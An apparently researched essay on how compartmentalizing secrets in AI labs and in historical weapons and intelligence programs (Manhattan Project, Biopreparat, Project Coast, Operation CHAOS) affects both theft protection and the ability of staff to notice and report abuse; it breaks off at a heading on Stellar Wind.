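An AI company has two main technical assets to protect: model weights and algorithmic secrets. The weights are a file that a thief with enough computing hardware can use immediately. Algorithmic secrets are the techniques for building models. A rival that steals them still needs enough hardware, data and skilled staff to train a model, but it can use them to improve every model it trains afterward.

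Model weights are easier to protect than algorithmic secrets because a company can keep the weights on a few servers and limit how fast data leaves them. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's research on the subject, told Tschirhart and Stockton that most work in AI labs doesn't require direct read access to the full weights of a frontier model. Algorithmic secrets exist in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads, and a person can sometimes explain one in a few sentences.

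Discussions of AI security usually start with *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, RAND, 2024), which defines five security levels by the strongest attack each should stop.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
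| 3 | Criminal groups, or insiders with fewer resources but real access | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups, in a routine operation | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends the levels to techniques. It draws on a workshop and interviews with 20 experts, and lists 44 ways to steal an algorithmic secret, from bribery to reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Compartmentalization is its central principle because it limits how much a single theft can expose and reduces the number of people who know everything.

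In a running example, a fictional Dr. Chen selects training data and wants to know how her data affects another team's secret recipe for training models cheaply. With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2 of compartmentalization, her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary. At level 3, both teams have codenames and separate nondisclosure agreements, and software monitors what passes between them. At level 4, each compartment has its own encryption keys, and two people must approve the summary. At level 5, the teams work in separate secure buildings, and Dr. Chen doesn't know who works in the other one.

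These steps would hinder a spy, but also an employee who suspected misuse. At level 3, repeated requests to several compartments can trigger an alert, and an employee checking a suspicion would make the same kind of requests. At level 5, two people who each held half the evidence might never learn of each other. From level 2 up, however, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' security measures include a way for staff to report problems, such as abuses by insiders, without fear of reprisal.

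Aschenbrenner made a more urgent case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He claimed that thousands of people across the leading labs had access to the most important secrets, with almost no vetting or division between teams. To protect those secrets from a determined Chinese effort to steal them, he wanted researchers to work in secure government-style facilities under constant monitoring and "rigid information siloing". Several people would have to approve any code before it could run. He thought only a government could provide such protection, because it can vet staff intensively and imprison people who leak.

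Aschenbrenner thought this was feasible because probably only dozens of people at a lab need to know the key details of any one breakthrough. He pointed to trading firms, which keep their edge even though an employee could give it away in an hour's conversation. Kokotajlo's warning about secret AGI also involves a few dozen people, but they are the ones who check whether the AI is trustworthy. A lab could restrict a training technique to 40 engineers and still let thousands of employees read the safety tests, so Aschenbrenner's argument doesn't by itself justify the secrecy that worries Kokotajlo.

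### What AI companies have lost and what they have changed

The best-documented theft from an American AI company was by Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. He copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While still at Google, he negotiated to become technology chief of one Chinese start-up and founded another. According to the 2024 indictment, he pasted text into a note-taking app on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDFs before uploading them, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

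In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft (US Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). In August the judge acquitted him of the espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (MLex, 2026, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, quotes the ruling). On September 1 the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding was appealing in October (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

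Aschenbrenner had cited Ding's arrest as a sign that there was probably much more undetected Chinese espionage. After the acquittal, the case is better evidence that one engineer can take a lot of confidential material than that a state sent him. Google had authorized Ding to see such material for his data center work, so tighter access might have reduced the number of pages he took, but not to zero. Better detection of copying would have helped more.

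OpenAI has divided its work more strictly since then. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that employees could access only projects they had specific clearance for, a practice known as "information tenting." The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* reports that during the development of the model o1, staff could discuss the project only with colleagues who also had access. The company sped up the changes after the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a rival model that January, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025).

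Disputes over OpenAI's security continued after the new rules. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that some employees began warning executives and the board before ChatGPT's launch in 2022 that controls were too lax to keep out foreign governments. OpenAI disputes the criticism and says it protects its sensitive systems, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reported on October 1, 2026, that three researchers had left over breaches of the company's information rules.

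Later that month, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. They say he had no authority to enter the room (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarizes the complaint). He is presumed innocent. If the allegation is true, it illustrates a limit of compartmentalization, which is that dividing knowledge among staff makes it more valuable to eavesdrop on the few people who still have all of it.

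### Can tight access prevent misuse?

Defenders of tight access can also argue that it prevents misuse. Developers train public models to refuse dangerous requests, but they often have internal versions without those safeguards, and anyone who can use one could ask it to plan a cyberattack. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that staff at both companies worry about their unreleased models.

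Suppose each person with access has a 0.1% chance of misusing such a model in a given year. The chance that at least one person does so is 63% if 1,000 people have access and 2% if 20 do. This is a strong argument for limiting access, even if nearly everyone is trustworthy.

The calculation covers employees who misuse a model on their own. It doesn't cover misuse by the director who decides who gets access, because the director stays among the 20. If the director misuses the model, cutting access from 1,000 people to 20 removes up to 980 possible witnesses.

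A company can reduce both risks by separating permission to run a model from permission to see how others use it. For example, twenty people might be able to run the unguarded version while a larger group reviews a record of their requests. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it monitors all internal model use that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Such monitoring guards against misuse by a director only if the director can't switch it off or choose who reads the results.

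### The costs of not sharing

Strict compartments slow research because new ideas often combine work from several fields. At RAND's highest security level, a researcher can belong to only one top compartment, can't work from home and may have to live on site. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that strong security was expensive but necessary against top adversaries, though they disagreed about when it was worth the expense. Engineers can also leave, and Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told Tschirhart and Stockton that top engineers would sooner join a start-up than move to rural North Dakota.

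Aschenbrenner replied that a country is better off keeping 90% of its research speed and its whole lead than keeping its full speed and losing the lead to theft. He also argued that companies that tighten security gradually will suffer less than those forced to do so in a crisis. The first argument works if security slows research by 10% and prevents the theft, but it is weaker if security slows research by 50% or the rival gets the secret anyway.

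The September 11 attacks showed that keeping information from colleagues can cost lives. In early 2000 the CIA learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected al-Qaeda member, had a US visa and that an associate, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. The government did not put either man on its terrorist watchlist until late August 2001. When an FBI criminal investigator in New York then asked to join the search for Mihdhar, headquarters told him that rules separating intelligence from criminal cases forbade it. The 9/11 Commission found in 2004 that everyone involved had misunderstood the rules, which would have let him help. Mihdhar and Hazmi were both among the hijackers. Rules against sharing can therefore block more than intended, because people who are unsure what the rules allow will usually stay silent.

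The Commission criticized the assumption behind need-to-know, that officials can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. It noted that officials risk punishment for sharing too much but not for sharing too little. It proposed that agencies write each report in its most shareable form, keep the sources and methods separate, let readers request more detail, and record who asked.

Wider sharing also carried risks. The Webster commission noted that, after the September 11 attacks, FBI managers removed some of the access restrictions on the database Hanssen had exploited because they were hindering the investigation. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, leaked some 250,000 diplomatic cables that the State Department had made available on a military network. Agencies have reason to fear both leaks and failures to share information, and a single rule about how many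 people should see a secret won't prevent both.

Another drawback, as Kokotajlo warned, is that rivals may learn about a secret AGI project while the public at home does not. RAND's security levels make this plausible. Level 3 protection would stop a criminal gang and most reporters or legislators, but not a foreign state that devoted 100 people and $10 million to getting in. Even at level 5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say only that a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of the top operations by the strongest states.

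But a rival who knows that a project exists may still lack its weights and methods. Fuchs mattered because he gave the Soviets a design. They would have gained much less from learning only that America was building a bomb. Kokotajlo's point is therefore a stronger argument against hiding an AGI project's existence and risks than against guarding its technical content. He also favors guarding the weights.

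### Which secrets require a hidden purpose?

Most of the security case for compartmentalizing AI work concerns technical content. Learning that a model sorts intercepted messages doesn't help a thief steal its weights. Dr. Chen can know that a recipe makes training cheaper, and even how her data affects it, without seeing how it works. The main exception is that a project's aim can hint at which methods work, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that a company might separate its existing capabilities from its future research plans.

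Operations are different because their purpose may itself be secret. If a foreign general learns that an AI system is reading his messages, he will stop sending them. But staff can usually know that the targets are foreign military officers, and what legal authority permits the surveillance, without learning the general's name.

| What is at risk | What must stay hidden | Must the purpose stay hidden from staff? |
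|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The file and the means of copying it | No |
| Algorithmic secrets | The techniques | Mostly not, unless the aim reveals the method |
| Informants and intelligence methods | Names and techniques | No |
| A current operation | The target, timing and sometimes the existence | In detail, yes; the kind of target and legal authority, usually not |
| An unannounced capability | The fact that it works | From those who don't build, test or use it |

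Managers can also share too much. Teixeira's unit gave its network technicians classified intelligence to help them understand the purpose of their work, when telling them whom the reports served would have been enough.

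## Did workers in secret weapons programs know what they were making?

Managers of secret weapons programs have often hidden the purpose of the work from the people doing it. Former staff of the American Manhattan Project, the Soviet organization Biopreparat and South Africa's Project Coast have described what they knew at the time. Their accounts help test the prediction that people who know a program's purpose sometimes protest or resign, while people with narrow tasks keep working and are surprised later.

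The Manhattan Project built a weapon the president had approved, during a war Congress had declared. Many people condemn its use, but nobody had diverted the project from its authorized purpose, so it is evidence of what workers can see, not a case of misuse. Biopreparat developed biological weapons on the orders of the Soviet leadership, in violation of a treaty the government had signed in 1972. Project Coast comes closest to misuse, because its managers called it defensive while some scientists in the program made poisons for assassinations.

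### What the Manhattan Project's workers knew

In his memoir *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), General Groves wrote that each person should know "everything he needed to know to do his job and nothing else." He thought this rule protected secrets and kept people from getting involved in work that wasn't theirs. The Manhattan Project's counterintelligence group enforced the rule and reported to him instead of through the Army's usual chain of command.

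The Manhattan Project employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak in mid-1944, most of them construction workers. *Life* magazine guessed in August 1945 that a few dozen people had known its full meaning and that perhaps a thousand others had known it involved atoms. The estimate of a thousand is probably too low, since the laboratories at Chicago and Los Alamos together employed several thousand people. But even 10,000 people would be less than a tenth of the staff.

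At Oak Ridge, about 10,000 young women ran the calutrons, the machines that separated the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. According to the National Park Service's *The Calutron Girls*, administrators gave them no clue what they were working on. The Department of Energy writes that managers said only that the work was vital to the war effort. The operators thought they were making "some sort of catalyst", according to an account from the Y-12 National Security Complex, as the plant is now called. Graydon Whitman, who also worked there, recalled in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Graydon Whitman’s Interview* that an Army major recruited him for a special project but could not describe it.

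One operator, Gladys Owens, returned in 2004 and told the plant's historian, Ray Smith, that she had never known what she was doing. She still didn't understand after he began to explain the knobs she had turned, but she remembered that any bobby pins in her hair would fly out. That was a clue, because calutrons contain enormous magnets. A physicist might have drawn a conclusion from it, but someone just out of high school had no reason to connect magnets with uranium, so recognition depends on training as well as access.

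The rule also applied to powerful outsiders. Groves said in an interview kept by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that he had not told a leader of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power company, why the Army was building its own steam plant in the region. Harry Truman, who had investigated war spending as a senator, learned the details of the project only after he became president in April 1945.

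### Did the rule slow the work?

Leo Szilard, the Hungarian-born physicist who first thought of the nuclear chain reaction, believed that compartmentalization delayed the bomb by a year or more. He argued that scientists could have realized sooner that they could separate enough light uranium for a weapon if the people who held the relevant facts had been able to combine them. Szilard was not a neutral witness, since Groves had tried to intern him as an enemy alien in 1942. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a history from the Energy Department's technical information office, describes him as frustrated and something of a pariah at the Chicago laboratory. But others also disliked the rule. Edward Condon, the associate director of Los Alamos, resigned after about six weeks in 1943, largely because of the security restrictions.

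*Los Alamos from Below* (1975), a lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman, describes young technicians whom the Army sent to Los Alamos to run calculations on punched-card machines without telling them what the numbers meant. They solved three problems in nine months. After Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, got permission for Feynman to explain the purpose, they worked nights, invented better methods and solved nine problems in three months. Their rate rose ninefold, although Feynman also reorganized the work.

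Feynman also said that workers at Oak Ridge were storing uranium solutions without knowing that water makes a chain reaction possible with much less uranium, so they could have caused a deadly accident. The Army let him explain the physics to the staff, who then changed the plant's design.

Ignorance of a program's purpose seems to have hindered routine work less than research. The Department of Energy describes a contest in which calutron operators outperformed a group of scientists. When something went wrong, the scientists kept adjusting the dials and trying to find the cause, while the operators called a supervisor. Someone who wants to hide a program's purpose can therefore do so with less harm to the work among machine operators than among researchers.

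### The scientists who knew about the bomb

Scientists at the Chicago laboratory, which designed the reactors for making plutonium, knew they were working on a bomb. In June 1945 a committee of seven of them, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, sent the government the Franck Report. The Franck Report warned that the United States would lose the world's trust and start an arms race if it used the bomb on Japan without warning. It proposed first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. A panel of four senior scientists, including Oppenheimer, advised the government that no technical demonstration was likely to end the war.

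Szilard then wrote a petition to Truman, and 70 scientists at Chicago had signed it by July 17. The signers asked him not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibility. Groves's office held the petition until August 1, and Truman probably never saw it. The Army kept it classified for years.

The Chicago scientists didn't all agree. In a poll of 150 of them that July, 15% wanted the military to use the bomb however it thought most effective. Another 46% favored a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender, 26% favored a demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers, and 13% opposed any military use.

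At Oak Ridge, scientists in the research laboratory circulated their own petitions about the bomb. The calutron operators, who lived in the same town, are not known to have protested before Hiroshima. This contrast is some of the best evidence that dissent appears where people know the purpose of their work.

But at Los Alamos, where the scientists also knew they were building a bomb, only one is known to have left on moral grounds. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team, had joined because he feared that Germany would get the bomb first. In his essay *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalled Groves saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. When Rotblat learned late that year that Germany had given up its attempt to build a bomb, he asked to leave. Security officers accused him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, but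 he showed that their evidence was false. He agreed to tell his colleagues he was leaving out of worry for his wife in Poland, so they didn't learn his real reason.

Rotblat therefore knew that the original reason for making the weapon had gone. Many of his colleagues didn't, although they all knew what they were making.

### Biopreparat's layers of cover stories

The Soviet government founded Biopreparat in the early 1970s as an apparently civilian organization for drugs and vaccines. Ken Alibek, who became its deputy head, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that it employed about 30,000 people at its peak, roughly half the people in the Soviet biological weapons program.

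*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes cover stories that the program's managers called legends. Outsiders and ordinary staff heard an "open legend" that the institutes did civilian research. Employees who needed to know that the work was secret heard a "closed legend" that they were developing defenses against foreign biological weapons. Only people with further access learned that the institutes were developing weapons.

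A defensive cover story works well in biology because the same experiments can serve defense or attack. A scientist who breeds antibiotic-resistant plague bacteria may be looking for a better treatment or making a weapon that doctors can't treat. An employee who realized that the civilian story was false would be told the defensive one, the "closed legend," and might stop asking questions because it seemed to be the truth.

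Besides keeping workers ignorant, managers gave them reasons to take part. Alibek recalled that when he joined in 1975, a KGB officer told him about the treaty banning biological weapons and said the Americans had signed it too but were lying. Alibek believed him and worked on weapons for about 16 years.

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a business trip to France. He revealed that the supposedly civilian organization was a front for an enormous biological weapons program, and the British and American governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about it. When their inspectors visited in January 1991, Soviet officials still insisted that the work was defensive. That December Ken Alibek, a more senior Biopreparat official, joined a return visit to the United States. He found that the Americans had abandoned their old weapons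 sites, concluded that the threat used to justify his work didn't exist, and soon resigned. In 1992 he left for the United States, where he confirmed Pasechnik's account.

Both men had a broad view of the program, which fits the prediction that people with such a view are the most likely to expose it. But unlike most of their staff, they could also travel abroad. A technician who learned the same facts might have had no one safe to tell, so these defections don't show that lower-ranking employees didn't know what they were making or were content to make it.

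### Project Coast

Project Coast ran from 1981 to 1995 and was much smaller. Wouter Basson, a military doctor, directed it through front companies that hid the military's involvement. Gould and Folb's *Project Coast* (2002) reconstructs the program from documents, interviews and court testimony. Its chemical company, Delta G Scientific, employed 165 people in 1987, about 20 of them scientists. The biological company, Roodeplaat Research Laboratories, eventually had about 70 staff, including a dozen scientists. Schalk van Rensburg, one of its directors, gave that figure in June 1998 to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated human rights abuses under apartheid.

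Some staff knew very little. Lucia Steenkamp, who did AIDS research at Delta G for her doctorate, thought Basson was a client from the state arms company and didn't realize she was working for a military front. Gerald Cadwell thought the company made only tear gas until December 1984, when he found a five-kilogram bottle of sodium cyanide while cleaning up after a laboratory fire. He told Gould and Folb that he "nearly died of shock", but he kept working there.

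Delta G's managers removed the labels from raw materials and gave the products code names. They called methaqualone, a sedative and common street drug, a "refinery catalyst", a cover story much like the one at Oak Ridge. Yet the production manager could often work out what he was making, and most of the staff learned from tearoom gossip what their colleagues were researching. Gould and Folb write that the real business of both companies was an open secret among Afrikaans-speaking scientists. Secrets were much harder to keep from trained people in a small community than from the calutron operators.

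Workers at Roodeplaat could guess what the products were for from what they were making. Klaus Psotta, a chemist, tested how stable the nerve poison paraoxon was in whisky, gin and nicotine. He testified that it would have been almost impossible to imagine any use for such mixtures except against enemies of the state, and that he had no objection in principle. In 1989 André Immelman, the head of research, gave poisons to police and other agents. His list included cigarettes with anthrax, chocolates with cyanide and 32 bottles of cholera bacteria.

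The need-to-know rule hid the victims from staff more than it hid the weapons. Daan Goosen, Roodeplaat's first managing director, said he and his colleagues had agreed early on that they never wanted details of any targets. They asked only how the poison would be given, because this affected the dose. People who suspect the worst may welcome a rule that spares them from confirming it. The rule also weakened the laboratory's checks. Van Rensburg chaired the committee that reviewed animal experiments, but managers didn't let him into the laboratory where his colleagues did the experiments.

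The Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *Special Investigation into Project Coast* found that only Basson understood the whole program. Daniel Knobel, the surgeon general who formally managed it from 1988, depended on him for information. For *South Africa’s chemical and biological warfare programme 1981 – 1995* (2005), Gould interviewed successive heads of the armed forces, and none could explain convincingly why the program existed or why it had focused on assassination weapons, tear gas and street drugs. Their ignorance may have been partly deliberate, since Gould and Folb think Basson's superiors probably wanted to be able to deny knowledge. Bale, in *South Africa’s Project Coast*, suggests that an unofficial chain of command may have operated alongside the official committee.

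### What happened to people who learned more

Some time after the mid-1980s, Immelman began to doubt that Roodeplaat's work was legitimate. Basson assured him that the State Security Council had approved every project. Immelman didn't know what the council was, but he accepted the answer. He later resigned himself to the likelihood that his poisons were killing people. When the government privatized Roodeplaat in 1991, he received 2.3 million rand.

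Van Rensburg resisted quietly. In 1985 Basson asked for a vaccine to prevent pregnancy and said it was for women soldiers in Angola. Van Rensburg didn't believe him and suspected the government might want to use the vaccine secretly on a large scale. But he kept the project going, partly because it took up at least 30% of the laboratory's research capacity, which left less for finding ways to kill people. When Roodeplaat's second managing director demanded some of the product, Van Rensburg refused. He told the Truth and Reconciliation Commission (1998) under cross-examination that his employer later moved him out of the laboratories and eventually demoted him to scientific adviser.

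Other staff were afraid. One scientist told Gould and Folb that Basson had warned him his life could be in danger if he left or spoke out. A Delta G scientist discussed a minor matter with his wife at home, and the next day Basson reprimanded him for it, which made him suspect that someone had bugged his house.

Jan Lourens, an engineer, had built equipment for both laboratories and headed several supplier companies, so he had seen nearly every part of the project. He had also overseen the manufacture of devices for injecting or applying poison. In 1993 he told Knobel about them, and Knobel replied that the offensive work had a separate reporting line. Lourens then flew to Cape Town to see the defense minister, who sent him back to Knobel, who sent him to Kat Liebenberg, the chief of the armed forces. According to Lourens, Liebenberg told him "those toys are mine, I want them back." Lourens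 buried the weapons on his farm instead of handing them over, and investigators dug them up in 1997. Goosen also told Knobel about problems at Roodeplaat. The Commission found that Knobel had known about the murder weapons and refused to address the concerns people brought to him.

### Payments that auditors couldn't check

Need-to-know rules kept Project Coast's spending secret, as well as its poisons. Basson bought equipment through foreign companies and bank accounts to get around international sanctions. Hercules Orffer, who transferred the money for Military Intelligence, testified that he collected instructions in a brown envelope from Basson's car. He accepted the reasons he was given because he had no need to know more.

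The internal auditor checked that signatures were correct and spending stayed within budget, but he never counted scientific equipment or chemicals. The external auditor relied on documents and Basson's word and never inspected the laboratories. When the military's inspector general asked for an independent audit, Basson advised the management committee against it on security grounds, and the committee agreed. In 1992 the military's head of finance repeatedly asked to see the project's contracts. He was told, among other excuses, that the only person who could get them was abroad. Even the project's security officer, who would normally have seen everything, reported to Basson and could not examine his transactions.

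The Commission found financial irregularities throughout the program and said the program had made self-enrichment possible. Prosecutors charged Basson with fraud, but the judge ruled that his hidden accounts and false documents had served the armed forces. Officials would have needed such accounts and documents whether they were evading sanctions or stealing money, so it was hard to tell from the paperwork which they were doing. Secrecy continued to obstruct investigators after apartheid ended. The Mail & Guardian reported that fraud investigators needed the cabinet's permission to trace the money abroad, and that objections from the armed forces and the National Party, which had governed under apartheid, delayed the answer.

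None of the insiders' complaints exposed the project. Reporters had revealed its existence, but most details emerged only after narcotics police arrested Basson in January 1997 on suspicion of dealing ecstasy. Investigators then found four trunks of project documents at an associate's home.

In April 2002 the judge acquitted Basson of all remaining charges, including murder and drug dealing. He found several witnesses unreliable and thought some had blamed Basson to avoid prosecution. The scientists had similar reasons to play down what they had known, although the surviving research reports confirm much of what they said about the poisons. The case is still controversial. Daily Maverick's *Wouter Basson could have been charged for atrocities* (2026) reports that Frank Chikane, a clergyman who survived a poisoning attempt in 1989, told an inquiry in May 2026 that prosecutors could have brought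 further charges.

### Why did only some of the informed people object?

| Group | Did they know the purpose? | Known objections |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge machine operators | No | None about the bomb before Hiroshima |
| Chicago scientists | Yes | A report by seven people and a petition signed by 70 |
| Los Alamos scientists | Yes | One resignation over the bomb |
| Senior Biopreparat officials | Yes | Two prominent defections |
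| Project Coast's scientists and managers | Mostly | Two people's complaints to Knobel and one director's quiet resistance |

Dissent appeared mainly among people who knew the purpose, as predicted, but most of them didn't object. Workload may explain part of the difference in dissent between Chicago and Los Alamos. By 1945 the Chicago scientists had finished most of their work on the reactors and had time to discuss what would follow, while Los Alamos was racing to test a bomb in July. Leadership mattered too, since Oppenheimer discouraged Edward Teller from circulating Szilard's petition at Los Alamos. Signing a petition was also much easier than resigning.

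Workers who learn what they are making may not object to it. When Feynman's technicians learned the purpose of their work, they worked harder. Rotblat thought that most of his colleagues had no moral scruples about the project and were content to let others decide how to use the bomb. Some of those who did have doubts were curious whether it would work or feared harming their careers.

Status is another possible explanation. Franck had a Nobel Prize and had joined the project on the condition that he could give his views on the bomb to someone at the highest level. The calutron operators had little influence and could easily lose their jobs. The news of Hiroshima on August 6, 1945, provides a rough test, because everyone at Oak Ridge then learned what they had been making. If only ignorance had kept the operators quiet, some should have protested at that point. Denise Kiernan, in *The Girls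 of Atomic City* (2013), describes celebration and pride, mixed with unease for some. Scientists organized the campaign against military control of atomic energy that autumn. However, the war was nearly over when the operators found out, and those who disliked the work could simply go home.

Fear probably mattered more in the two abusive programs. Szilard could send his petition through official channels and keep his freedom, but Soviet scientists risked prison and Project Coast's staff received threats. The record would also be missing people who, out of the same fear, objected only in private or found an excuse to leave.

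Workers' beliefs about the enemy may have mattered as much as their knowledge of the weapon. Rotblat left after learning that Germany had no bomb project, and Alibek left after seeing that the Americans had no biological weapons program. Szilard had urged the United States to build the bomb because he feared a German one. *William Lanouette's Interview*, a National Museum of Nuclear Science & History interview with his biographer, describes Szilard's efforts to curb the bomb's use after Germany surrendered. A director can therefore tell staff exactly what they are building and still keep their support by making a claim they can't check about an enemy.

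When Basson first approached van Rensburg, he said that Soviet-designed toxins had reached Angola and might soon harm South African troops. Gould and Folb found no reliable evidence that those troops ever faced a chemical attack there.

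## How did abuses in compartmented intelligence programs come to light?

Project Coast's secrets came out mostly because narcotics police arrested its director over something else. Newspaper reporters revealed two American intelligence programs, the CIA's Operation CHAOS and the surveillance program Stellar Wind. Official investigators later read both programs' files and interviewed many of the people involved, so their reports show roughly when insiders first recognized a problem and how much later the public found out.

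### Operation CHAOS

The law that created the CIA in 1947 denied it any police or internal security functions. In the summer of 1967, after riots in several American cities and growing protests against the Vietnam War, President Lyndon Johnson pressed CIA director Richard Helms to find out whether foreign governments were behind the unrest. On August 15 one of Helms's deputies told the head of the counterintelligence staff to set up a group to investigate. A year later the group received the code name CHAOS.

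The group could lawfully look for foreign links, but doing so almost inevitably meant collecting information about Americans, and it collected far more than it needed. *Special Operations Group*, a chapter of the June 1975 report by Vice President Nelson Rockefeller's commission, counts some 13,000 files, including about 7,200 on US citizens, and a computer index of 300,000 names. The group opened a file on the publisher Grove Press because it had published a book by Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who spied for Moscow. Analysts then clipped reviews of one of the company's erotic films for the file. On three occasions the group used agents to gather purely domestic information inside the United States, which the commission found exceeded the CIA's authority. The CIA repeatedly told the White House that it had found no significant foreign connection, but the White House kept asking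 it to look harder.

CHAOS was a compartment within the CIA's counterintelligence staff, which was itself compartmented. The CHAOS team, which grew to 52 people, worked in a vaulted basement away from the rest of that staff. CIA stations abroad sent their reports on dissidents through a single channel to the operation's chief. Only the head of counterintelligence and his immediate assistants could learn of proposed operations. According to a CIA memo of May 1969, Helms told the CHAOS chief to hide some activities even from the head of counterintelligence.

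As a result, nobody clearly had the job of checking the work. The chiefs of CHAOS and of counterintelligence both told the Commission that Helms was the real supervisor. Helms said he had expected the CHAOS chief to report through counterintelligence as usual and hadn't known about the domestic use of agents. CHAOS was not put through the annual review that most of the CIA's clandestine programs received. The Commission found no sign that anyone had asked the agency's general counsel whether the operation was legal. When a team from the White House budget office inspected the CIA's field operations, officials deliberately didn't mention CHAOS. The Commission concluded that the secrecy and isolation had "prevented any effective supervision and review" by officers outside the project.

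Witnesses told the Commission they kept CHAOS secret to protect the privacy of the Americans in its files and because they feared that colleagues who learned only parts of the operation would misunderstand it. The Commission added that the CIA's leaders knew CHAOS came close to what the law forbade and expected a public outcry if it was exposed.

### Who inside the CIA noticed

The CIA formally briefed more than 600 employees on CHAOS, and many officers had to know about it just to handle its cables. In 1971, 14 mid-level officers whom the agency had brought together to discuss its problems wrote two memos questioning whether the operation was proper. Only one of them had received a briefing, but several others apparently knew enough to agree, much as the staff in the earlier arithmetic could recognize misuse by pooling the few facts each of them knew.

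The unease had begun by September 6, 1969, when Helms sent the heads of the CIA's directorates a memo assuring them that CHAOS observed the ban on domestic activity and telling them to support CHAOS. The Commission thought he wrote it partly to answer dissent within the agency. Some of that dissent was territorial, since division chiefs disliked giving up control over intelligence from their own regions. But one division, which gave CHAOS a single lead to a potential agent, wanted "nothing to do" with the operation, mainly because its staff thought the domestic work belonged to the FBI.

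Helms knew the legal limits on the CIA's work. In February 1969 he sent Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, a CIA paper on student unrest that included a section on American students. He warned in a covering note that this section was "not within the charter" of the CIA and that the paper would embarrass everyone concerned if people learned of it.

The main obstacle in this case was therefore that objections went to the director who had approved the operation, not that too few people could recognize the problem. With 600 people briefed, the earlier formula predicts an almost certain objection even if only 2% of them would object, and several did. Compartmentalization helped the director mainly by keeping independent reviewers away from the files. Because he held all the evidence, his critics had only suspicions.

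In November 1972, CHAOS officers refused to let the CIA inspector general's staff see their files or discuss specific operations. The refusal attracted attention, and a month later the agency's executive director reviewed the operation, but the review didn't end it. A December 5 memo recorded Helms's view that CHAOS was legitimate and could not be stopped "simply because some members of the organization do not like this activity."

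### The order to report everything

A different scandal broke the deadlock in the spring of 1973, when it emerged that the CIA had lent equipment to E. Howard Hunt, a former officer working for the Nixon White House. Hunt had then helped organize a burglary at the office of a psychiatrist whose patient, Daniel Ellsberg, had leaked the Pentagon Papers. James Schlesinger, who had replaced Helms that February, hadn't known about the CIA's help and didn't want any more surprises.

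In his *Memorandum for All CIA Employees from the Director* of May 9, 1973, Schlesinger ordered everyone at the agency to tell him about any activity, past or present, that might fall outside its charter. He invited former employees to come forward as well. He also issued a standing order that anyone who received instructions that seemed to conflict with the charter must inform the director immediately.

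Schlesinger's memo addressed several effects of compartmentalization. Employees could report the piece they had seen without working out the whole scheme, because the director's office could combine their reports. They didn't need to find a safe person to tell, and keeping quiet now meant disobeying an order. The replies filled 693 pages and became known as the "family jewels." They covered mail opening, wiretaps on reporters, surveillance of protesters and plots to kill foreign leaders. The method depended on a new director who had no part in the old operations, and Schlesinger probably wouldn't have sent the memo if Hunt's burglary hadn't embarrassed him.

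William Colby, who succeeded Schlesinger that year, restricted CHAOS in August 1973 to collecting information abroad and closed it on March 15, 1974. He didn't tell the public. On December 22, 1974, Seymour Hersh reported in the New York Times, citing "well-placed Government sources," that the CIA had run a massive and illegal domestic intelligence operation. Two days later, Colby sent President Gerald Ford a report on the matter. Kissinger summarized it for Ford in *Colby Report* and said that Hersh's article had directly prompted it. The CIA (1975) published Colby's report the following July.

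CHAOS was exposed nine months after the CIA had ended it, so the exposure mattered mainly for what followed. President Ford appointed the Rockefeller Commission, both houses of Congress opened investigations, and in 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). FISA generally requires the government to get an order from a special secret court before it wiretaps people in the United States for intelligence purposes, and makes it a crime to conduct such surveillance without legal authority.

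### Who could know about Stellar Wind

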